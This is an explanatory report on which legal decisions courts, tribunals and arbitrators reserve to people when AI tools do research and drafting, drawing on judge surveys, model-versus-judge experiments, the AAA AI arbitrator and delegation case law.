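# Reserving legal decisions to people when AI does research and drafting

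## Legal decisions, legal tasks and the present use of AI

Courts, tribunals, government agencies and law firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the law, summarise files and draft documents. These institutions can specify in advance certain choices, called *reserved decisions*, that a named person must make, whatever the software produces. A court might reserve the finding that a witness lied, for example, but let software transcribe that witness's evidence. Reserving decisions is awkward in practice because people rely on research, summaries and drafts when they make them.

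Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, a set of guidelines for US judges, uses "AI" to mean computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, and "generative AI" to mean AI that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Generative tools include ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, and the newer research features of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big legal databases.

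### One case from filing to judgment

In this report, a *decision* is a choice that determines, or helps to determine, someone's legal position. It may be a finding on disputed facts, an interpretation of the law, a use of discretion or an outcome. A *task* is work that supports a decision and, most importantly, that someone can check against a source or a stated standard without making that decision.

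Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for £18,000, the unpaid balance on a kitchen extension. The homeowner says that the roof leaks and that the builder agreed by telephone to take £6,000 off the price.

The court office receives the claim, checks the fee and the addresses, and enters the details in its case management system. These are tasks, since anyone can compare the entry with the form. They are dull but still carry risk. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of US state courts, staff ranked data entry as the most error-prone step in moving a case along. Then the homeowner's defence arrives nine days late. Recording the date is a task, but choosing to accept the late defence is a decision, because a refusal could lose the homeowner the case before anyone has looked at the roof.

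The next task is finding the law. Anyone can check whether a judgment exists and whether it contains the words a lawyer quotes from it. Choosing which of forty judgments governs a contract means interpreting the law, so it is a decision. Choosing which judgments to put before the judge is harder to classify. *Descriptive selection* means reporting what someone said or wrote, by whom and in what order, in a way that a reader can check at the source, such as listing by date every appeal judgment since 2010 that cites a given section. *Normative selection* means choosing what is relevant, decisive or credible, such as picking the three cases that matter. A good research memo nearly always contains some normative selection, whether a person or an AI writes it.

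At trial, producing a transcript and compiling a chronology of every email are tasks. Whether the parties ever made an agreement by telephone is a decision for the judge, and it probably depends on whom the judge believes.

Little of the work of applying the law to those facts counts as a task. A clerk can check that the judge's draft covers every element the law requires, but anyone who checks whether the leak was serious enough to justify withholding payment has to decide that question themselves.

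The judge also has discretion, meaning a choice among lawful answers, over matters such as whether to admit a surveyor's report submitted late and how much of the winner's legal costs the loser should pay. Setting the share of costs is therefore a decision, while calculating the interest on the debt is a task.

When a judge prepares written reasons, setting out the history of the proceedings, checking citations and proofreading are tasks. Choosing the grounds is a decision, and the losing side's lawyers will examine those grounds for a basis to appeal. Sealing, recording and sending out the order are tasks for the court office, but the judge decides its terms, such as how much must be paid and by when.

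This small dispute involved several decisions, at least one of them made long before the trial. An institution that reserves any of them needs a *decision point* for each, which is the step in the workflow where the named person makes the reserved decision and records it. Some may also be *non-delegable decisions*, which the law forbids the person responsible to hand to anyone or anything else. Reserved and non-delegable decisions overlap but are not the same. For example, a court can require a judge to rule on late defences even where the law would let a clerk do it.

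### Four functions that software can take over separately

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), a human factors paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, separates four functions that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, which the paper grades on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes one option and executes it if the person approves. At the top, the computer acts without regard to the person.

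The model came out of work on systems such as air traffic control, but legal tools fit it fairly well.

| Function | Legal tools | Choice that can slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Intake of electronic filings, transcription, database search | Which papers and cases reach the judge |
| Analysing it | Summaries, chronologies, checks for inconsistency | Which facts look important |
| Selecting a decision | A suggested sentence or damages figure, a draft order with a result in it | The outcome |
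| Carrying it out | Recording, sealing and sending the order | None, if the terms match what the judge decided |

The third column shows why the distinction between tasks and decisions is needed alongside the four functions. Even if a court banned software from the third function, the software could still influence results through the first two, which involve normative selection. Chatbots make this worse because a single request to summarise a file and draft an order covers gathering, analysis and selection, with no pause at which a person would naturally step in.

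Judges can keep the functions apart if they choose to. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of the UK evidence, lists four uses of AI that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has described. All four are gathering or analysis: transcription, administrative searches of emails and files, spotting inconsistencies in draft judgments, and spotting combinations of details that would identify someone in an anonymised judgment.

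### What judges use AI for

The best numbers on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 active judges, grouped them into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and drew about 29% of each group at random. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire to the 502 selected judges in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

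Of those 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases. Another 1.8% (two judges) selected "make decisions".

The survey used a random sample, which is a real advantage over polls of volunteers. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, as far as the team knew, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had done so. The team puts the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but that covers only sampling error, not the effect of the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of AI users among all 502 judges sampled could range from 14%, if none of those 390 used AI, to 91%, if all of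 them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong feelings about AI may well have been more willing to reply, and nobody knows in which direction that skews the result. Only six appeal judges replied, which is too few to support any claim about appeal courts.

The judges' answers are also inconsistent. On one question, 38.4% said they had never used any listed tool, while on another, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. The difference comes from fifteen judges who reported using a tool and then reported not using AI. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight or very light use. Some judges may also not think of an AI feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the questionnaire didn't define the term.

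A more important gap here is that about 33 judges used AI for legal research but only five ticked "inform decisions", even though legal research has hardly any other purpose. Perhaps the rest took the phrase to mean asking for advice on the outcome. Or perhaps they think of research as coming before the decision, in which case they would not notice if it had begun to influence their decisions. A questionnaire about habits can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't trace how AI output is used in judgments.

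Judges also know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. While 39.8% reported that others in their chambers use it for research, some admitted that they were guessing. A third of judges permit AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Even those who permit it often don't allow it for writing. LawNext, a legal technology news site, quotes one judge who allows AI but has "a firm policy" against using it to generate the content of orders or opinions.

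Newer figures suggest that courts' use of AI is rising. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), by March 2026 federal judges were trying generative tools on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, and one Florida magistrate judge had used AI to research a point during a hearing. In August 2026, the Thomson Reuters Institute reported that about half of judges and law clerks in state courts used AI for legal research. However, its sample was 116 people, many of them administrators and clerical staff, so that figure may rest on a few dozen answers. The institute's parent company also sells Westlaw, a legal research service. Individuals seem to be adopting AI well ahead of their courts. Just over 10% of respondents worked in courts that had built AI into their operations, and most respondents who used AI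 relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge who had lost a clerk to budget cuts now uses AI to transcribe hearings and compare them with the law.

Brazil has gone further, with AI in use in 94% of the judiciary, against 59% of federal and state public bodies, according to Camargo (2026) in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to National Council of Justice data cited by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to a high-volume civil court only because he was willing to build its workflow around AI. He denies that this is blind delegation and says his team checks everything.

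Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot since April 2025. Sargeant recounts that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents but did the evaluation personally. Lawyers are adopting AI quickly too. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that use rose from 30% to 62% in two years, and that research was again the most common use.

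### What judges say they would keep

Judges who use AI heavily still insist that they decide. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, draws on one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Several compared AI to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. That habit is sensible but hard to keep up in unfamiliar areas of law, where help is most tempting. The researchers picked these judges as early adopters and relied on their own accounts of what they did, so the judges' agreement is good evidence of a shared norm but weak evidence of practice.

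*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three focus groups in which 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, were asked which parts of their job needed a human. Their answers included finding facts at trial, sending someone to prison and taking children from their families. A judge who mostly tries cases put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary". On taking children from their families, another judge said, "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." Several comments favoured letting AI resolve simple small claims, such as a £500 dispute over a used car.

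The boundary was not entirely firm. One participant thought that setting out the facts on appeal, after a trial judge has found them, was tedious work that AI could take over. Another wanted AI to read the paperwork and offer "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is", which is the third function. One judge thought that fifteen years of AI decisions elsewhere might change what the public expects of courts. Only one of the 12 sat in the county court, so we can learn little from this group about the judges with the largest routine caseloads.

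Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the same discussions, reports that judges regard some functions as "fundamentally human and non-delegable". "Non-delegable" here expresses a professional conviction, which may or may not match the law.

### Signing a decision and making it

The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, a person who reviews or approves a system's output before it takes effect. UK policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main protection, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether such oversight works.

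*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a July 2025 order in which Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, on an early draft, which then went onto the docket by mistake without his chambers' standard review. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. In October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the injunction he had later granted and sent the case to another judge.

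Inventions like these at least leave evidence, and the state's lawyers caught them within two days. The builder's case can go wrong even if the tools invent nothing. Suppose one tool summarises 300 pages of correspondence. Every sentence of the summary is true, but it omits an email in which the builder writes "as we said on the phone, call it twelve". A second tool drafts a judgment that finds no agreement on price. The judge reads the draft, thinks it sound, rewrites two paragraphs and signs it.

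The judge would deny that this was *rubber-stamping*, meaning approval without an independent judgment of the merits, and her edits would support her. But *meaningful human involvement* is review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result, and she lacked the information. The homeowner owes £6,000 under her order because of an email she never saw. She may also have been affected by *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information contradicts it, or *anchoring*, the influence of a first figure, draft or suggestion on later judgment. A court that tracked its *override rate*, the share of cases in which the person departs from what the system proposed, would record this case as agreement with the draft.

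## Why some decisions are reserved to people, and what consent changes

The judge in the builder's case signed a wrong order because a summary left out one email. A better tool would have included it. Suppose a court could buy such a tool, and tests showed that it decided small building disputes more accurately than judges do. Only some of the reasons for leaving the decision to the judge would still apply. A court that doesn't record why it reserves each decision won't know which ones to reconsider when the software improves.

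### Five grounds for reserving a decision

The most obvious ground for reserving a decision to people is competence, meaning that they make it better than software does. A court that relies on this ground has to follow the test results. If software calculates interest reliably but can't tell whether a witness is lying, the court lets software do the calculation and reserves questions of credibility to people. If next year's software judges credibility better than people do, the court has to hand over those questions as well.

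Authority is a different reason to reserve decisions. The judge can order the homeowner to pay because the state appointed her, by a legal procedure, to make such orders. A law professor who read the same file and reached a better answer could not make that order, and neither can a program. A court following this reasoning would reserve every ruling with legal force for judges, including routine ones, but it could give a program some very difficult analysis that has no legal effect until a judge adopts it. The worry is that a judge might meet this requirement just by signing what the program wrote, and laws differ on whether that is enough.

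Someone must also answer for a decision. Appeal courts correct judges, newspapers criticise them by name, and disciplinary bodies can seek their removal. These measures mean little for a program. A signature isn't enough to make a person accountable, because blaming her for an error only makes sense if she had a fair chance to catch it. The judge is formally accountable for the missing email, but she had no such chance because nobody had shown it to her.

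People who lose also need a chance to contest the result, which requires reasons they can dispute and someone with the power to change the outcome. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) relies on this reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He accepts that a government may use AI to set the amount of someone's pension, but argues that a court's final ruling is different because it is the pensioner's last chance to challenge that amount. On this view, software could make the earlier decisions as long as a person makes the final one.

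The remaining ground is the relationship between judge and judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy certain judgments should come from people who could themselves be subject to them. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day stand trial. A program can't go to prison or lose a child, so on this view it shouldn't impose either, however accurate it is. This reciprocity ground suggests reserving a short list of grave decisions, close to the list UK judges gave in Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's focus groups. It offers little reason to reserve a dispute over a used car. Its weakness is that the reversal of roles is mostly hypothetical, since a judge who sentences burglars runs very little risk of facing a burglary charge.

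Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that such arguments establish a general right to a human decision. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the quality of the state's reasoning, and finds that none of them justifies such a right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court. His objection most weakens the arguments from competence and from the demand for reasons, because human judges also make mistakes and hide their thinking. It weakens the argument from authority less, because Huq is asking what the law should guarantee, while whether a judge may hand over a ruling today depends on who holds the power now.

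| Ground | What a court would reserve | Does better software remove the ground? | Does the parties' consent remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Whatever people still do better | Yes | Yes, if they knowingly accept a less reliable result |
| Authority | Every ruling with legal force | No | In arbitration, largely; in court, only if legislation allows it |
| Accountability | Decisions for which someone must answer | No | In part, since the public also has an interest |
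| Chance to contest | The last decision open to a party | Only if people can test its real reasons | Often, since parties can usually give up an appeal |
| Reciprocity | Guilt, prison, the removal of children | No | Doubtful |

### How well models apply the law

Competence is the easiest of the five grounds to test by experiment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already overtaken by publication. They gave it an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. In that case, a trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

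Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent (an earlier appeal ruling) that judges received and how likeable the defendant was. Some judges received a precedent under which prosecutors need not prove specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that favoured overturning it. Separately, some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Of the two factors, only the precedent should affect the appeal.

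Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Overall, the judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. The precedent did affect GPT-4o's decisions, but whether the defendant was sympathetic had no statistically significant effect. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Legal scholars call this way of deciding *formalism*, meaning that the judge applies the legal rule and ignores the rest. *Legal realism* is the view that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own values, whatever they write in their opinions.

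GPT-4o followed precedent only partly, though. Posner and Saran's regression implies that it upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when the precedent pointed to overturning it. They suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so upholding was not a legal error, but the paper's description of a competent judge "who applies precedent correctly" is generous. The human results are uncertain too. The judges had an hour to work with an unfamiliar body of law, and they upheld the conviction *more* often when the precedent favoured overturning it. With 31 people spread over four versions, that difference may well be noise.

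*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the follow-up, used a more ordinary case. It replicated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply a rule that selected the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges told they sat in South Dakota had to apply a standard that selected the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

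GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time.

That gap probably overstates the judges' failings. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it also requires judges to weigh the place of the injury and several other connections. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, which seems defensible under the standard. Wyoming's rule allows a cleaner comparison. By the paper's regression estimates, the judges followed it about 77% of the time, which reduces the model's lead from 48 percentage points to 23. Most of the remaining gap comes from one version of the case, in which the rule capped a sympathetic plaintiff's damages. Only a third of the judges who saw that version applied the cap, but very few judges saw it.

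On the narrow question of whether a model can apply a stated rule to settled facts, then, people have lost any clear advantage.

### Following precedent and the rest of judging

The main reply is that following the law as written is only part of a judge's job. The judges who avoided the cap may have misread the file, but they may also have thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. On the realist view, such small departures keep the law tolerable. In 2019, after the experiment had ended, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down that cap.

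This history supports the reply less than it first appears to. The Kansas court had the power to strike down the cap, did so openly, and gave a constitutional reason that lawyers could dispute. A trial judge who quietly picks Nebraska law to reach the same result does none of those things. The episode is a good reason to have people on the courts that change the law, but a weaker reason to let every judge depart from it.

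In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran instead argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students would make better judges. That doesn't follow, because students could be better at applying a precedent to agreed facts and still be hopeless at running a trial or weighing a witness's evidence. The resemblance is also weaker for some newer models. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, its rates of upholding differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60.

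A related finding matters for people's chance to contest a decision. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but now justified the result by citing policy and the realities of war. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner counts this as an obstacle to AI judges because a model writes plausible reasons, but nobody can be sure that they explain its decision. That is a fair point, although sympathy seems to have influenced the 31 human judges too, and none of them mentioned it in their reasons.

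Both experiments also used questions with known correct answers, which many of the decisions that courts might want to reserve don't have. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports on 20 models playing jurors in 500 criminal cases that the researchers wrote to be uncertain. Each case produced 960 verdicts, across 12 juror profiles and versions with and without a statement from the defendant. On average, the most common verdict in a case made up 64.5% of the total, and only three cases had unanimous verdicts. Some of that disagreement comes from the profiles and statements, which the researchers varied on purpose, so the result doesn't show that any one model is erratic. But it suggests that in a close case the answer could depend on which product the court bought and how someone set it up.

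According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 questions of historical legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found the answers inconsistent over time. A court that relied on such a model could therefore change how it reads a statute by accepting a software update. Human judges disagree with one another too. Because nobody can score the answers to questions like these, comparing the competence of judges and models doesn't clearly favor either, and the argument has to be about who should decide.

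### Why a list based on competence expires

The results for other models in Posner and Saran's car accident study show how quickly a finding about AI competence can go out of date. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 50%, slightly below the judges. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it favoured the law of the parties' home state regardless of its instructions. Yet GPT-4o, an even older model, scored 90%.

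Competence varies by model and kind of question, so a list of reserved decisions based on competence needs fresh tests with each new version. A court that had tested GPT-4.1 would have had a sound reason to reserve choice-of-law questions, but after testing GPT-5 it would have had no reason based on competence to do so. A court that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have needed to add those questions back to its list.

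Authority doesn't depend on any of this. Nobody had appointed GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 to decide cases. A list of reserved decisions based on authority changes when a legislature changes it, which is slower and happens in public. The practical danger is confusing authority with reliability. If a court defends reserving a decision by pointing to invented citations, when its real reason is that the law gives the decision to a judge, the defence will look unconvincing as soon as the citations are reliable.

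### Vos on consent

Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, assumes that AI will decide cases at least as reliably as people, and far more cheaply. He still wants people at the centre of final decisions that affect lives, because judges are the last resort for anyone with a wrong to put right. He makes an exception for parties who have accepted another method in advance.

In his April lecture, Vos added a second condition to the exception. He said people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation that follows a careful debate. By August he was treating the matter as one of constitutional principle. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, calls it essential to the rule of law to resist judicial decisions made by machines without the parties' consent.

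Vos's first legal argument is that an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that some lawyers disagree. His second, which doesn't depend on the first, is that the right to a human judge is so deeply built into existing law that only legislation could change it. If an injured claimant and an insurer both wanted a machine to set the damages immediately, they could not get that from an English court, however informed their consent.

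Vos still expects people to want it. He suggests starting with calculations such as injury damages and the value of shares in company disputes, and he cites a French group, Le Club des Juristes, which has recommended considering algorithms for injury compensation. He also points to eBay, which says it resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention.

Vos says the hardest problem in this area is the line between decisions a machine makes and decisions it only assists. A research tool that can find the relevant cases can usually also recommend who should win, and it does so much faster than a judge can check. Vos predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will approve them under pressure of time and money. That prediction needs to be tested against evidence, but if it is even partly right, his consent rule has a large gap. The rule requires parties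 to agree before a machine decides their case, but not before a machine recommends a result that a judge then signs, so a court under pressure could avoid the need for consent by adding a signature. Closing the gap requires judges to check properly, and Vos himself observed in February that the time and expense of checking are the problem with assisted decisions.

His critics include Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, who describes his own approach as "relatively conservative". Vos reports that Bell worries about poor training data, bias, invented material, confidentiality and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Several of these objections concern competence and will weaken if the tools improve. Posner doubts that anyone could reproduce the system of appeals, appointments and political pressures in which judges work, and in close calls he wants "a human to flip the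 coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School. This last argument is about accountability, so it would hold even if AI decided close cases fairly.

From the other side, Huq's reasoning would make consent less important, because people could have a right to a well-tested machine instead.

Consent has its own problems. Vos imagines litigants choosing a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, over a wait of months or years for a judge. Many would choose the quick decision, but partly because the wait is long, and the state controls how long it is. Only the two parties consent, yet court rulings guide later cases, so people who were never asked also have an interest in who develops the law. That interest matters a good deal when a case raises a new point of law, though little in the dispute over the builder's £6,000.

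### How the AI arbitrator works

Consent can change more in arbitration than in court, because an arbitrator's power comes largely from the parties' agreement. They agree to let a private person settle their dispute with a binding decision, called an *award*. Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties should not choose a process led by AI.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers an AI arbitrator. It launched on 3 November 2025 for documents-only construction cases (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025) and has since expanded to commercial disputes. Cases must have two parties and rest on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the documents-only limit excludes any case that depends on witness testimony or credibility. The AAA has therefore reserved judgments of credibility to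 people, apparently on the ground of competence. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits complex or subjective cases.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and *AI Arbitrator* page set out the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration, provided the parties had already agreed to use the AAA.
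2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The software selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias, in which case the AAA removes that arbitrator and the software picks another.
4. The software writes a timeline and an account of the whole case, on which the parties can comment. It then analyses the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the analysis or give feedback on it.
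5. The software drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the split of costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part.
6. The arbitrator signs the award, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

The second and fourth steps improve on what happened to the homeowner. If he had seen the summary of his 300 pages, he might have noticed that the builder's email was missing. But the parties don't see the analysis of key issues or the draft award, where the software chooses what is decisive and who should win.

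The AAA describes the software's role in ways that don't fit together well. Under the rules, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision in the case". On its website, the AAA advertises "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. Mayer Brown reports that an AAA official told a conference the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". The description in the rules seems the most accurate of the three, because software that drafts an award with a sum of money in it has selected an outcome, even if a person can later change it.

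The important question is how often arbitrators change the draft decision. The parties have no way to find out, so they agree to human review without being able to check that it is more than a formality. They never see the draft, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any later lawsuit. An earlier version of the American Arbitration Association's rules had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed", which makes the power to disagree explicit, but only the override rate would show whether arbitrators use it.

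*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA says early results show cases finishing 20–25% faster, with cost savings of at least 35%. These figures may well have begun as projections, since Quinn Emanuel reports nearly the same ones while saying that no award had been issued. The AAA also estimates that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 20–25% figure. None of these numbers measures whether the awards are right. The slow start is mild evidence against Vos's expectation that parties will choose machine decisions in large numbers, but it covers only a few months and one narrow type of dispute.

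Consent here seems fairly strong while both parties are businesses and either can refuse the AI arbitrator once a dispute has begun. It would be weaker if a company wrote the AI arbitrator into its standard terms. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment cases, where one side usually drafts the contract and the other just accepts it.

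### When nobody agreed to the AI

The courts have said little about arbitrators who use AI without asking the parties. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant against the video game company Valve accused an AAA arbitrator of exceeding his authority by merging claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 that would have let the court hear it on other grounds. The court therefore did not decide whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT in that way or whether it would have mattered. Vos understood the AI arbitrator's ceiling to be $25,000 or $50,000, so challenges to its awards would probably also fall below the federal threshold and have to go to state courts.

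Court challenges to arbitration awards made with AI would be hard to win. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most US arbitration, a court can cancel an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that one invented citation would be enough to cancel an award. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, thinks an award's legal standing is uncertain if no person signs off on it. Vos adds that a losing party might resist enforcement abroad under the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign awards, by arguing that an award made by a machine offends public policy.

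At least one challenge has succeeded. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance without an obvious sign, such as an invented case.

Professional guidelines are stricter than the courts have been so far. Under the 2024 guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), arbitrators must not delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI, especially their decision-making, and AI must not replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. Under the 2025 guideline of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a London-based professional body, arbitrators similarly should not give up their decision-making powers to AI, and they remain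 responsible for the whole award whatever tools they used. Neither document has the force of law by itself.

The AAA's process appears to breach the SVAMC standard, because the software analyses the case and proposes a result before the arbitrator decides. The AAA would presumably answer that the parties redefined the mandate by asking for someone to review and finalise a machine's preliminary decision, so an arbitrator who does that has delegated nothing. The claimant in *LaPaglia* had made no such request. If his accusation was true, the arbitrator handed over work that the parties had given to him personally. Whether a use of software is a breach can therefore depend on what the parties agreed to, which makes the wording of the consent clause unusually important.

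Legislators may take that choice away from the parties. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state's Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, which protects arbitration agreements from state rules that disfavor them. He can imagine a state instead forbidding only fully automated arbitration. Such a ban would still allow the AAA's process, even if its arbitrators never changed the drafts.

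## Legal tests of who made a decision

If an arbitrator signs every draft award unchanged, no one can tell from her signature whether she decided anything. Courts faced this problem long before AI, mostly in disputes over ministers and agency heads whose staff did the work. Their tests, and newer ones in data protection law, differ in what a challenger has to prove and what happens if the challenger wins.

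An invented case helps to compare the tests. A government agency uses an AI tool that reads each benefit claim and its supporting papers, then proposes to pay or refuse it. An official reviews the proposed refusals. She approves 98% of them in under two minutes each, and every refusal letter carries her name.

### Delegation and the *Carltona* exception

The oldest rule is *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate), which means that someone given a power by law can't pass it on. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to discipline dockers but left suspensions to the port manager. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid.

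Taken literally, the rule would bring government to a halt, because statutes give ministers far more powers than they could exercise in person. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) supplied an exception. An official had requisitioned a factory during the war, and its owners argued unsuccessfully that the people with the legal power had never considered the matter. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes Lord Greene's reasoning that officials normally exercise ministers' powers under the ministers' authority. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) explains that the law treats the official as the minister's alter ego. The official's decision is legally the minister's, so no delegation has taken place, and the minister remains responsible for it.

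The exception has limits. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, under an order that a junior minister had signed. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Daly's *Escape from Carltona* notes that the court gave weight to the seriousness of the decision, which meant possibly indefinite custody, although earlier authority had doubted whether seriousness was relevant.

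A statute can also exclude *Carltona* by requiring the minister to act in person. Administrative Law Matters, a public law blog, discusses *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), which concerned a power of this kind that let an Australian minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one. Officials screened requests to use the power, and the appellants' requests never reached the minister. The High Court of Australia held that the officials had exceeded their power, because choosing which cases were exceptional enough to pass on meant judging the public interest, and only the minister could do that. The officials had only filtered requests, without claiming to exercise the minister's power, and many agencies would readily give that filtering to software.

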